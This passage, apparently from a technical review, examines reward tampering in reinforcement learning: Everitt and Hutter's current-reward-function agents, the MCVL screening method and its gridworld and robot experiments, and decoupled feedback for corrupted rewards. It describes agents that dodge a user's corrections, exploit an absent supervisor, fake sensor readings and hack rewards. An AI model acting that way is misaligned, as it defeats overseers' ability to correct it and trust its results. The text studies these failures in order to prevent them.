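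Neither agent steps on a parameter tile to raise its reward, so both avoid tampering in the narrow sense. But the TI-considering agent dodges the user, which violates the first of the two conditions. Whether current-reward-function agents tamper therefore depends on the variant and on whether avoiding correction counts as tampering.

A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to change its reward function or to preserve it, so it can change the function by accident. Early versions of Everitt and Hutter's paper point out that such an agent would walk across the parameter tiles if they lay on its shortest route, even though this would change its objective. An observer who only counted steps on the tiles would record this as tampering. The last version says that the agent will not modify the tiles. This fits the board in the paper, where the tiles lie well away from the goal area, but it may not hold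 on other boards. The designers could add a penalty for stepping on the tiles, but Everitt and Hutter consider it an empirical question whether anyone can write such a penalty reliably for a complicated environment.

The early versions also separate two degrees of corrigibility, the willingness of an agent to accept correction. A weakly corrigible agent has no incentive to prevent the user from changing its objective. A strongly corrigible agent also has an incentive to keep the channel for corrections working and to avoid actions that would be hard to undo. TI-ignoring agents are weakly corrigible but generally not strongly corrigible. In one example, an agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The user wants only a million diamonds, and the agent can predict that the user will change the reward function once those are made. It starts the process anyway,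 because its present reward function rewards every diamond.

The better variant depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent clearly does better on a board where the function is wrong at the start. If the function were right and a vandal could reach the parameter tiles, a TI-considering agent would be safer.

### Conditions behind the argument

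The argument depends on some easily overlooked assumptions about the reward function, which Everitt and Hutter state explicitly. The function must be private, so that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent's choices. If other people could read it, the agent might gain by changing it, for instance to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also assign rewards to states of the world and not to its own parameter values. A function that rewarded a particular setting of Θ would restore the incentive to tamper with Θ.

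A TI-considering agent needs a further assumption, that changes to the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke the user into changing the function to learn something useful from the reaction. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this problem because it plans as though its later selves will not see the new function. Finally, some reward function has to exist at every step, which rules out actions that break it. The authors expect real systems to satisfy these assumptions only partly and recommend judging each case separately.

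### What the designers have to supply

A current-reward-function agent needs access to the reward function itself, not just the stream of rewards an ordinary reinforcement learner uses, so that it can compute the reward for a state without visiting it. Everitt and colleagues explain in their blog post that the game's designers can provide this access by telling the agent how the parameter tiles describe the reward function. Receiving the correct formula in advance gives the agent substantial information that the standard agent lacks, since the standard agent has to discover by trial and error that the tiles affect its reward.

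A current-reward-function agent needs a model of the world to simulate the consequences of its actions. Everitt and Hutter mostly assume a perfect model, and think it is usually straightforward to extend the approach to an unknown transition function. The TI-ignoring agent only has to predict states, while the TI-considering agent must also predict how the reward parameters will change.

Planning with a model does not by itself prevent tampering. Many model-based learners also learn to predict rewards from the rewards they have received. If such a learner accidentally steps on the parameter tiles a few times, it will find that rocks in the goal area bring reward afterwards. A good model will predict this, so the planner will choose to go to the tiles. Like a current-reward-function agent, the learner simulates future states and scores each one, but its scores are predictions of future rewards,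 not outputs of the current reward function. The paper therefore recommends querying the current function directly.

When the paper came out, one reader objected in an online discussion that the game labels too neatly which actions affect the agent's goals, when in reality these would be a messy subset of all the actions that affect the world. Everitt replied that the labels are only for analysis. The agent chooses among ordinary actions that change an ordinary environment, and its design requires query access to the reward function but no list of forbidden effects.

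The reply is correct about the objective, since the sum above has no term for tampering. But someone still has to identify the reward function and connect the planner to it before the planner can query it. On this board, the function consists of two numbers. When a person rates an assistant's work, there is no comparable function that the assistant could apply to imagined states, so the designers would have to approximate one from the person's feedback, which the assistant may be able to influence.

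### Corrupted inputs and influenced feedback

Another reader of the paper remarked that the authors had solved what Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of AI agents, had called the easy problem of wireheading. Wireheading is an older name for an agent taking control of its own reward, after 1950s experiments in which rats stimulated their own brains through implanted electrodes. Everitt agreed that the easy problem corresponds to tampering with the reward function and the hard problem to tampering with the feedback that shapes it. He added that Demski's division leaves out a third problem, tampering with the function's inputs.

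A reward function in a physical machine works on observations, which the agent can manipulate. If the agent applies even its current reward function to the predicted camera image, a plan to glue a picture of the finished task in front of the camera gets full reward. Everitt and Hutter propose applying the function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that put up the picture itself should still believe that the task is unfinished. This approach depends on the accuracy of those beliefs, and the designers need a reward function that can take them as input.

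Feedback becomes an issue when the agent acts on its reward function while still learning it from a user. The early versions of the paper illustrate this with another rocks-and-diamonds board, on which an expert gives correct information about what the user wants and a fool approves of everything. In a variant where both chase the agent to give it feedback, the TI-considering agent runs away from both. Once either catches it, it flees only from the other, even if that is the expert. Protecting the current reward function, which seemed useful when that function was correct, here keeps the agent from learning.

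An appendix to the early versions works out a simplified case in which the fool always names rocks. The user wants diamonds, and the expert has already told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. Looking for a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, while collecting a rock always succeeds. If the agent looks for diamonds twice, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool first, the learned reward function changes to reward rocks, and the agent then collects one for a certain reward of 1. The standard agent therefore asks the fool. The TI-ignoring agent evaluates the second plan with its current learned reward function, under which a rock is worth nothing, so it looks for diamonds.

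The TI-ignoring agent thus has no incentive to seek out the fool, but it may still get bad information. If no one has told it anything yet, it may wander until it meets the expert or the fool, and then optimise whatever reward function results. Everitt and Hutter conclude that correct feedback must be much more likely than incorrect feedback, and that a mistake must not perpetuate itself. Otherwise, one visit to the fool could lead the agent to keep visiting the fool and avoid the expert. A key safeguard they cite is decoupled feedback, which would let the expert warn the agent from a distance.

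Other proposed agents do care about the quality of their feedback. One treats everything the user provides as evidence about the intended reward function and tries to maximise that function. Its only reason to influence the evidence is to make it more informative. However, to reach the right conclusions, it needs a correct model of how feedback depends on what the user wants, including that the fool's answers are worthless. Another agent optimises the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed, harmless policy, so it must reason about what would have happened under that policy. Designers would have to give either agent considerably more than a reward function to query.

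### Derived policies

Everitt and Hutter derived each agent's policy from its objective and diagram, without training any of the agents. The paper gives pseudo-code for the agents but no measured rewards, numbers of training runs or learning curves. The pseudo-code for the TI-ignoring agent evaluates every possible policy, and the TI-considering version goes through every combination of state and reward parameters. With four possible moves per step, ten steps allow more than a million action sequences, so a practical agent would have to approximate the calculation or learn a policy from experience.

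Citing theoretical work on interrupted and modified actions, Everitt and Hutter suggest that some forms of SARSA, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, may be naturally TI-considering and Q-learning naturally TI-ignoring. Q-learning's update uses the value of the best next action, while SARSA's uses the value of the action the agent actually takes. If a changed reward function makes the agent act differently later, SARSA's estimates can come to reflect this, but Q-learning's need not. This difference concerns only how an algorithm treats its own later behaviour, so an ordinary Q-learning agent that trains on the observed reward still has an incentive to step on the parameter tiles.

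DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of small test environments, has included a playable version of rocks and diamonds since August 2019, the month the paper appeared. For the experiment in their blog post, Everitt and colleagues trained an agent on a version of the game where the agent could change the rules by pushing words around.

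## Learning under the current reward function

The planning agents in the rocks-and-diamonds game could query their reward function directly. An ordinary learner can only estimate what is valuable from the rewards it receives, so corrupt rewards can distort its estimates.

Suppose a learner has a reward model, a program that predicts the reward in each state, and the model predicts −1 for a rock in the goal area. The learner then happens to step on a switch, pushes a rock into the goal and receives +10. If each new reward moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards that reward, this experience raises the prediction from −1 to 0.1, which is slightly positive. The next +10 raises it to 1.09. The reward model was supposed to make tampering unattractive, but tampering has changed the model.

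Everitt and Hutter (2016) worked out an answer for ideal agents in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has two sets of beliefs, one about the reward it will observe and one about the true value of each state. For example, a chess program can be certain that deluding itself would make it observe the reward for a win. But if it does not yet know which positions are wins, it gives the deluded position only a small probability of being one. The agent may take only actions for which the two sets of beliefs agree, which removes the incentive for self-delusion. This method requires that at least one such action exist and that the designers write down the candidate utility functions by hand.

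A learner may also steer what it learns. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), an agent on a grid of twelve squares asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching a pile of money, and the doctor's gives 1 for reaching a stethoscope. The experiments illustrate how agents that can influence the learning process learn the wrong thing, choose to "learn" when they already know the answer, or refuse to learn at all.

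### Screening each experience

Opryshko and colleagues applied the current-reward-function principle to algorithms in the Q-learning family. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent and uses the agent's current estimates to decide whether to learn from it.

MCVL extends an existing algorithm, called the base learner. In gridworlds this is DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. In tasks with continuous movements it is TD3, which trains an additional network to choose actions. Both train on random batches from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. A transition consists of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. MCVL adds a reward model and controls which transitions enter the buffer.

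When a transition arrives, the program compares its reward with the reward model's prediction. If the two differ by less than a threshold, the program adds the transition directly to the buffer. In the gridworlds the threshold was 0.05, with rewards scaled between −1 and 1. If the difference is larger, the program first checks the transition by making two copies of the agent's networks and giving both the same number of training updates. One copy trains on the existing buffer, while the other also gets the new transition in every batch. These updates do not affect the agent itself.

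The program then runs the two resulting policies in a simulation, from the same starting states. It scores a run of n steps as

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R is the reward model and Q the value function, which stands in for everything after the last step. Both stay fixed at the agent's current values, whatever the copies have learned. The program averages the scores over many runs. If the copy that trained on the new transition scores at least as well as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If it scores worse, the program discards the transition and resets the environment.

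In the rocks example, suppose the copy without the new transition brings a diamond to the goal by step 5, and the copy with the transition flips the switch and brings a rock there by step 8. The current reward model gives +1 per step for a diamond and −1 for a rock. With a discount factor of 0.95 and 30 steps, leaving out the final Q term, the diamond policy scores about 11.2 and the rock policy about −9.0. The rewards the rock policy would observe add up to about +90, but the comparison doesn't use them. So the program discards the transition, and the reward model never trains on the +10.

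The reward model here plays the same role as the parameters Θ_k did for the planner on the board. The planner used its current reward function to choose actions, whereas MCVL uses it to choose what to learn from. The agent explores exactly as the base learner does, so it will still flip the switch during training if a random move takes it there, but MCVL should keep it from learning to do so regularly. This is enough in a simulation that resets after each rejection, but an agent that could do lasting damage by tampering once would need other protection.

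Several details of the procedure come from early versions that failed. At first the program trained only one copy and compared it with the agent's current policy. The copy sometimes won only because it had trained for longer, so the program could accept a bad transition. When the simulated runs were too short, a hacking policy that stayed where it was could outscore a non-hacking policy that first had to pass through low rewards. In the rocks-and-diamonds task, the program at first started its simulations from the agent's current position. Once a rock was in the goal area, nothing could remove it and the comparison always gave the same result, so the simulations now begin from the start of an episode. The reset after a rejection also helps the copies learn. Without it, if the agent tampered again in the same episode, the buffer held no chain of transitions leading to the second act, and the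 copies could not learn how to repeat it.

### A guarantee with a condition

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the check works if the scores are accurate enough. If each copy's score is within ε of its true expected return, MCVL always rejects a transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. At worst, the estimator overrates the worse policy by ε and underrates the better one by ε, which narrows the gap between their scores by 2ε. By the same reasoning, MCVL never rejects a transition that would raise the true return by more than 2ε. If the true return would change by 2ε or less, MCVL may accept or reject the transition.

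The size of ε depends on two errors. Let ε_R be the largest difference between the reward model and the true reward for any state and action, and ε_Q the largest error in the value function. If the simulation is exact and the program averages over enough runs, then

ε ≤ ((1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)) ε_R + γⁿ ε_Q

Take a discount factor of 0.9, runs of 10 steps, a reward error of 0.05 and a value error of 1. Since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.349, the bound is

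6.513 × 0.05 + 0.349 × 1 ≈ 0.674

and MCVL is certain to reject any transition that would cost more than twice this, or about 1.35. If the highest reward is 1 per step, the highest possible return is 10, so the guarantee covers losses of more than about 13 per cent of the maximum.

Longer runs rely less on the value function. With 30 steps, the threshold in this example falls to about 1.04, but it never falls below 1 because the small reward errors also add up. Lengthening the runs lowers the threshold only if ε_Q is greater than ε_R/(1 − γ), which is 0.5 here. With the discount factor of 0.95 the gridworld experiments used, the same two errors give a threshold of 2 at every length.

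The condition is harder to meet than it looks from these numbers, because ε_R is the worst error anywhere, including on the switch, the bucket or whatever else produces the false reward. The agent has no reliable data about those places, so its reward model can only generalise to them from others. If it predicts a high reward there, ε_R is large and the guarantee is very weak. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a small ε is not assured. They also argue that the bound is pessimistic, since the same estimator scores both copies and many of its errors cancel.

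The result also covers only one decision at a time, so it does not limit the total loss from a long series of slightly harmful transitions that are each accepted. It does not apply to transitions that go unchecked because their rewards are close to the prediction.

### Four gridworlds

The experiments covered seven tasks, with 10 random seeds for each agent. Opryshko and colleagues compared MCVL with its base learner, with an oracle agent that trained on the true reward, and with a Frozen agent that stopped learning after pretraining. All of them began with the same pretrained networks and buffer. In the gridworlds, pretraining took place in a Safe variant of each task, and the agents then moved to the Full variant. The Safe variant looked the same as the Full one and gave the same rewards, but offered no opportunity to hack.

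The base learners pursued the false reward, while MCVL ended close to the oracle in every task. The comparison therefore meets the basic requirement that an ordinary learner with the same start and opportunities goes wrong.

Box Moving, which the paper introduces, is the simplest case. The agent moves up and down, and stepping on an arrow tile pushes a box that way. The designers want the box to go up, and each time it reaches the top it returns to the centre. In the Full variant, a cell at the bottom gives a spurious reward of +5 whenever the agent presses it. To press it repeatedly, the agent has to keep stepping on down-arrows, which push the box down. DDQN learned to do this, while the MCVL agent kept pushing the box up.

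A method that rejected every unfamiliar reward would also have passed this test, so the paper adds a No-Hack variant in which the +5 is in the top cell, where collecting it does not interfere with pushing the box up. MCVL rejected nothing and learned the best policy, which includes collecting the new reward. This is good evidence that the check responds to the behaviour a reward leads to and not just to whether the reward is unfamiliar.

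Absent Supervisor is a gridworld from DeepMind's collection in which the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment tile. In the original version, the agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. A supervisor is present in half of all episodes, and the agent loses 30 for crossing the tile only in those episodes. True performance subtracts this penalty whether or not the supervisor is present. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there, so an ordinary learner takes the longer path when supervised and crosses the tile when not.

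In the Safe variant, the supervisor is always present, and the reward model learns to penalize the tile. Later, the agent crosses the tile unsupervised and receives no penalty. A copy trained on this crossing uses the tile more often, and the current reward model penalizes each visit, so MCVL rejects the transition. The agent does not alter the reward process here, so this tests reward hacking in general rather than tampering.

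MCVL's good result in Absent Supervisor weakened when the environment changed after pretraining. When Opryshko and colleagues drew ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change, MCVL detected the harmful transitions less consistently. Pretraining had not included such images, and the neural networks' reward predictions were far off. Removing two walls after pretraining opened a route that avoided the punishment tile and was shorter than the old detour, though still longer than the short cut. MCVL could learn this route but became less reliable at rejecting the short cut.

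In Tomato Watering, also from DeepMind, the agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. If it steps into a bucket, all of them look watered. DeepMind's designers asked how an agent could know that the bucket only changes what the agent sees, and is not a device such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once.

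MCVL cannot detect this from the observations either. If the simulation reproduced what the agent sees in the bucket, the reward model would count a full set of watered plants at every step, and the bucket policy would score higher in the comparison. Opryshko and colleagues therefore supplied a simulation that tracks the plants' actual state. MCVL then avoided the bucket, but they report that it mitigates hacking in this task only with such a simulation. This resembles Hibbard's 2012 proposal, which Everitt and Hutter and their co-authors took up, to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world. In the experiment, however, the designers provided accurate beliefs, so the agent did not have to form them.

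The rocks-and-diamonds task resembles the game in the theory paper but is simpler. A diamond in the goal area pays +1 per step and a rock −1. Flipping a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to +10 without changing the true reward. If a diamond and a rock are then in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 11 per step, but the true reward is 0. Pretraining used a board without the switch. DDQN pursued the rocks, while MCVL stayed with the diamonds, as a current-reward-function agent should.

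Of the gridworlds, this one comes closest to testing the original proposal with a learned policy, but its task is easier than the original in one respect. The reward function is correct from the start and there is no user for the agent to avoid, so the agent can fail by changing the function but not by resisting a correction.

MCVL reached strong performance faster than the oracle in Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, even though it had worse information. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that rejecting transitions that would change behaviour drastically early in training acts as a curriculum, in which the agent learns easier behaviour first, but they did not test this explanation.

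### Three simulated robots

The other three tasks use MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robots. Reacher is an arm that should touch a target, Ant is a four-legged walker, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner. Each task has an additional source of false reward.

The arm gets a bonus of 50 if its tip stays in one small region for 15 consecutive steps, as if it were holding down a hidden button. The target moves to a random place in every episode. TD3 consistently discovered the button once a target lay inside the region, and MCVL filtered out the transitions that earned the bonus.

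For the walker, high contact forces at high speed corrupt a motion sensor and bring a bonus of ten times the force. For the runner, the bonus comes from an optical sensor that fails when the front of the body is too close to the ground at high speed. In the Ant task, pursuing the bonus also made TD3's learning unstable, and TD3 earned a lower evaluation return than the oracle, which never received the bonus.

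None of these tasks had a Safe variant. The agents pretrained on random movements in the Full environment, using 30,000 steps for Reacher and 100,000 for each of the other two tasks. Random movements almost never trigger the bonus, because it requires holding still in one spot or running fast in a particular posture. The Frozen agent did much worse than MCVL, so MCVL did not succeed merely by staying close to its pretrained behaviour.

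On average, MCVL performed comparably to the oracle, but in two of ten Ant seeds and one of ten HalfCheetah seeds it ended below the worst oracle seed. Its HalfCheetah average was slightly lower than the oracle's, though within the margin of error. Opryshko and colleagues think MCVL may sometimes reject legitimate transitions in HalfCheetah, or that the frequent resets interfere with learning.

### Which parts of the method matter

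Comparing the agent's policy before and after each single update, instead of making a long forecast, did not reliably prevent hacking in Box Moving. One update hardly changes a policy. Behaviour shifts only once the value function favours the new course, and by then the reward model has also learned the false rewards, so the agent's estimates already favour the change. The long forecast predicts how a transition will affect the policy while those estimates are still uncorrupted. With too few forecasting updates, some harmful transitions got through, and MCVL slowed the learning of the hack without stopping it.

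Giving rejected transitions a large negative reward also worked less well than discarding them. The punished transitions accumulate in the buffer and teach the copies to avoid the hack. A copy that avoids the hack cannot show what the next hacking transition would lead to, so the check can no longer detect that transition.

The agent could not reach the best performance when it discarded every surprising transition without first making a forecast, because some surprises are useful. Checking every transition had no clear benefit over checking only the surprising ones.

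Pretraining was necessary but could be short. Without it, MCVL behaved like the base learner, since an estimator that has learned nothing about the task provides no basis for rejecting anything. In Box Moving, some seeds avoided the hack after only 100 pretraining steps and all did after 300, although most had not yet found the best policy for the Safe variant by then. The reward model therefore needs to be only roughly accurate at first, and the agent can learn to do the task well later.

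The most informative comparison removes the check. The agent fits its reward model during pretraining and never changes it afterwards. The policy and value function continue to train on every transition, using the fixed model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This is perhaps the simplest way to make a learner optimise its current reward function.

This much simpler agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. These include the tasks with the hidden button and the switch that changes the reward for rocks, which are two of the clearest cases of tampering. For these five tasks, the experiments support the principle of learning under the current reward function more strongly than they support MCVL's complex way of applying it.

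In Absent Supervisor, the simpler agent's performance collapsed, and nine of its ten seeds ended below the worst oracle seed. It seems more likely that the agent was exploiting mistakes in its fixed reward model than that it was reward hacking, as the paper's main text claims. By the paper's definition, reward hacking raises the observed return, but the appendix reports that the observed return stayed low too. Similarly, in one Ant seed, the return that the model predicted rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

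The two agents differ in more than the check, although Opryshko and colleagues present the comparison as isolating its contribution. The MCVL agent also keeps updating its reward model on the transitions it accepts, so it can correct early mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues had a good reason to freeze the other agent's reward model, because without a check it would soon have learned the false rewards. But the result does not show how much of MCVL's advantage in Absent Supervisor comes from rejecting bad transitions and how much from learning from good ones.

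Tomato Watering cannot settle the question because the simpler agent, which went for the bucket, has no simulation step and so could not benefit from the special simulation that tracks the real plants.

### Comparison with staying close to a safe policy

A common way to limit reward hacking is to penalise an agent for moving away from a policy known to be safe. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a version in 2025 that compares how often two policies visit each situation. The agent maximises

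J(π) − λD

where J(π) is the observed return, D measures how far the policy's pattern of visits is from that of the safe policy, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

It is hard to find a weight λ that allows improvement and still prevents hacking. Suppose the safe policy has an observed return of 6, the oracle's policy 10 and the hacking policy 40, with distances of 2 for the oracle's policy and 3 for the hacking policy. The oracle's policy beats the safe policy only if 10 − 2λ > 6, which requires λ < 2. It beats the hacking policy only if 10 − 2λ > 40 − 3λ, which requires λ > 30, so no weight meets both conditions.

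Opryshko and colleagues checked how often a suitable weight exists in their gridworlds, using the Frozen agent's policy as the safe one. They turned each agent's value estimates into a policy either with softmax, which makes higher-valued actions more likely, or by taking the highest-valued action except for a random choice 5 per cent of the time. They also tried two standard measures of distance between distributions, KL divergence and the square root of χ². The table gives the percentage of the 10 seeds in which some λ put the oracle first.

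| Policy | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight worked for any seed, which is unsurprising because the switch makes the reward for a rock ten times the reward for a diamond. In Absent Supervisor, the outcome depended heavily on how the policies chose their actions. A weight that worked for one seed might not work for others, and designers would have to find it without knowing the true reward.

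However, the test is a calculation about three fixed policies, and nobody trained an agent with the penalty. That agent might have found another policy that slightly improved on the safe one without hacking. The two methods' requirements also differ less than they first seem to. MCVL doesn't require a safe policy, but in the gridworlds it requires data from a Safe variant, and anyone with that variant can train a safe policy in it, as the Frozen agent shows.

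### What designers have to supply

Clean data are the hardest requirement to meet. The researchers built a Safe variant of the rocks task by removing the switch, which required knowing that the switch was the problem. Designers who know that much could often fix the fault instead. The requirement is easier to meet if a laboratory version of a task happens to lack the fault, because then nobody needs to know about it. Data from random behaviour do not require a separate variant, but they are clean only if the hack is hard to find by chance. The researchers had made sure of this in the three robot tasks. Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations, simpler tasks or filtered records as other sources but do not test them.

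MCVL also needs a way to simulate the two policies. The main experiments simulated them with the environment's true dynamics. Box Moving was the only one of the seven tasks also tested with a learned simulation, a small neural network trained on 50 episodes of random moves, and MCVL still matched the oracle. The simulation does not have to be exact as long as the honest policy still scores higher in it than the hacking one. However, Tomato Watering shows that a simulation can be wrong even when it exactly reproduces what the agent observes.

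On the robot tasks, the checks made training take 1.8 times as long as with TD3 alone for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah, where it rose from 65 minutes to 272. The slowdown depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers a check. In every gridworld, a single check takes as many network updates as the agent's entire training in the Full variant: 1,000 in Box Moving, 10,000 in Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering, and 15,000 in Rocks and Diamonds. This much computation is practical for networks with two layers of 128 units but would be a serious obstacle for large models.

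Checking does not help if the initial reward function already rewards the wrong thing. In the boat race that OpenAI described, the points for hitting targets were part of the ordinary score. A reward model trained on seed data from that game would assign high reward to hitting targets, so a policy of circling in the lagoon to hit them would pass every comparison. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this case and regard their method as a complement to better reward design.

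They also warn that a poor initial estimator can entrench bad preferences. Protecting a reward function can then conflict with correcting it. Suppose the seed data had mistakenly rewarded rocks and penalised diamonds, and a user then repaired the reward function. The next diamond would give a reward of +1, but the reward model would predict −1. A copy of the agent trained on this transition would collect diamonds, the old reward model would score it badly, and MCVL would reject the correction just as it rejects a hack. In this respect, MCVL behaves more like a TI-considering agent than a TI-ignoring one. To change the task, the designers would have to switch off the check or retrain the reward model themselves.

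Almost all the evidence for learned current-reward-function agents still comes from this one paper. It was due to be presented at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Montreal in August 2026, and it appears that no one has independently replicated it yet. The paper describes its tasks as a demonstration across different kinds of hack, not a controlled benchmark.

Other recent tampering experiments used ordinary learners, and they give some idea of how far learned behaviour can depart from a computed optimum. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) calculated the best policies for small puzzles with keys and doors in which the agent could also tamper with its reward. At the two settings it reports, the best policy tampered once or twice and still reached the goal within 13 steps, and tampering added only 0.012 or 0.048 to its return. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) trained agents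 on a similar puzzle with a different reward. The agents solved it on all 20 seeds when they could not tamper, but on only 4 of 20 when they had a free reset action, which they typically used more than 45 times per episode late in training. The figures are not directly comparable because the rewards differ, but they suggest that a learner can get stuck on tampering even in the kind of task where an optimal agent would gain very little from it.

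## Reward information from other states

MCVL could reject a false reward only because its reward model had first been trained on clean data. Everitt and colleagues instead tried to protect the agent by giving it readings of the same reward from several states. Some readings may be corrupt, but the agent can compare them.

An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it has no information from other states to compare. Each state is therefore called self-observing. The robot's only evidence about the shower's reward comes from a sensor that the shower has short-circuited. If the robot goes to the kitchen, it gets a reading only for the kitchen, which doesn't correct the false reward of 1 for the shower.

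Sampling the reward repeatedly in the same state helps if some of the samples are correct. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) covers this case, in which an adversary may arbitrarily change a portion of the reward samples but the others still carry information about the true reward. In a corrupt state of a CRMDP, every sample is false, so the agent needs information from other states to correct the error.

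### Readings taken elsewhere

Everitt and colleagues define a CRMDP with decoupled feedback as a tuple

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, R, {R̂_s}⟩

The first five parts are the same as before. In place of the corruption function there is now a collection of observed reward functions, one for each state s the agent may be in. At each step in s, the environment picks a state s′ at random and the agent sees the pair

⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩

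where R̂_s(s′) is the reading for s′ that is available in s. If s offers no reading for s′, the agent sees the blank symbol # instead. Corruption is any difference between a reading R̂_s(s′) and the true reward R(s′). In the shower, the robot might see ⟨shower, 1⟩. In the kitchen it might see ⟨shower, 0⟩, because someone there has told it that standing in the shower is useless. An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which R̂_s(s′) is blank whenever s′ is not s.

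An observation graph has a dot for each state and an arrow from s to s′ if the agent can get a reward reading for s′ while in s. If the states are the five rooms of a house, an ordinary agent's graph has five separate dots, each with one arrow that loops back to it. With decoupled feedback, arrows also run between dots, and several may point to the same one, so the agent can assess that state from more than one place.

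*Reinforcement Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2020) uses a similar graph over pairs of states and actions. Each side observation is a fresh sample from the true reward distribution, so there are no false readings to detect, and the additional arrows only let an agent learn from less experience.

### Two states, at most one corrupt

The smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and two possible rewards, 0 and 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A corrupt state can give false reward readings for both states, while a non-corrupt state gives only true ones.

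Suppose a decoupled agent gets readings of 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂ in both s₁ and s₂. An ordinary agent gets the reading of 0 for s₁ while in s₁, and the reading of 1 for s₂ while in s₂. The table shows which states would have to be corrupt to produce these readings under each of the four possible true reward functions.

| True rewards (s₁, s₂) | Corrupt states, decoupled feedback | Corrupt states, ordinary reward |
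|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | s₁ and s₂ | s₂ |
| (0, 1) | None | None |
| (1, 0) | s₁ and s₂ | s₁ and s₂ |
| (1, 1) | s₁ and s₂ | s₁ |

The decoupled agent can rule out every row that requires two corrupt states, which leaves only (0, 1). The ordinary agent can rule out only (1, 0), so three reward functions remain, and they differ on which state, if either, is better. This ambiguity is called partial identifiability, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines as several rewards being equally plausible given the feedback.

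The decoupled agent was lucky that its readings agreed. If s₁ had given (0, 1) and s₂ had given (1, 1), either state could be corrupt. The agent would know that s₂ is worth 1 but not whether s₁ is worth 0 or 1, and it would need a reading from a third state to find out.

### When the agent can learn the true reward

Decoupling alone does not escape the no-free-lunch theorem. If corruption is unlimited, the agent cannot distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one in which all states are corrupt in a consistent way. Everitt and colleagues therefore carry over their earlier assumption, under which the safe states and all but at most q of the risky states give only true readings or blanks.

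They then prove that the agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. It must be able to get from any state to any other, and for every state s′ at least one of these conditions must hold:

- the agent can get a reading for s′ in a state that it knows to be safe;
- the agent can get readings for s′ in more than 2q states.

The first condition suffices because the agent can believe the reading from the safe state. Under the second, the agent takes the majority reading. At most q readings are false, so at least q + 1 are true, and the true ones all agree.

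For example, let q = 2 and suppose the robot can observe the shower's reward from five rooms. The shower and the steamy bathroom next to it both give a reading of 1, while the kitchen, the living room and the bedroom give 0. If the shower were truly worth 1, three rooms would be corrupt, one more than the assumption allows, so its true reward must be 0. With only four rooms, the readings could split two against two, and the robot could not tell which pair was correct.

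The robot also learns from the vote which two rooms are corrupt, so it can trust all the others. One reading from the kitchen is then enough to settle the value of a room that it can assess only from there. Everitt and colleagues mention that excluding corrupt states step by step in this way would slightly weaken the theorem's conditions.

The rest of the proof shows that the agent will eventually collect all the readings, even if it only wanders at random. Let D be the longest expected journey between any two states by the best route. The best route takes at most 2D steps at least half the time, and a random walk happens to choose the same actions for 2D steps with probability 1/|A|^(2D), where |A| is the number of actions. On average the walk therefore reaches any given state within 4D|A|^(2D) steps. Each visit yields a reading for one of |S| states, and there are |S|² pairs of places and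 readings to collect, so the expected total is at most

N = 4D |A|^(2D) |S|³

N is finite, which is enough for the theorem, but very large. On an open grid of 5 × 5 tiles with five actions and D = 8, it is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps. An agent that knew the layout and stayed on each tile until it had seen readings for all 25 tiles would need about 2,400 steps on average.

Once the agent knows the true reward, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. A second theorem shows that, under the conditions above, regret per step falls to zero over time for the CR agent, which treats readings only as evidence about the true reward. With ordinary feedback, the same agent's regret per step could approach 1.

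To prove this, Everitt and colleagues build a comparison policy that explores until it knows the true reward and then switches to UCRL2, an existing algorithm with a regret guarantee for ordinary MDPs. After t steps its total regret is at most

N + cD|S| √(t |A| log t) + √t

for a constant c. Every term grows more slowly than t, so the average per step shrinks to zero. Now suppose that the CR agent's regret kept growing in proportion to t in some possible world. The agent gives that world a positive probability, so after enough time its expected regret over all worlds would exceed that of the comparison policy. But the CR agent by definition has the lowest expected regret of any policy, which is a contradiction.

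### Four kinds of feedback

The two conditions can be used to compare ways of telling an agent what people want. Ordinary reward does worst because the agent can assess each state only from that state. This gives one place to assess it from, and 1 is greater than 2q only if q = 0. The conditions therefore hold only if every state is safe or nothing is corrupt.

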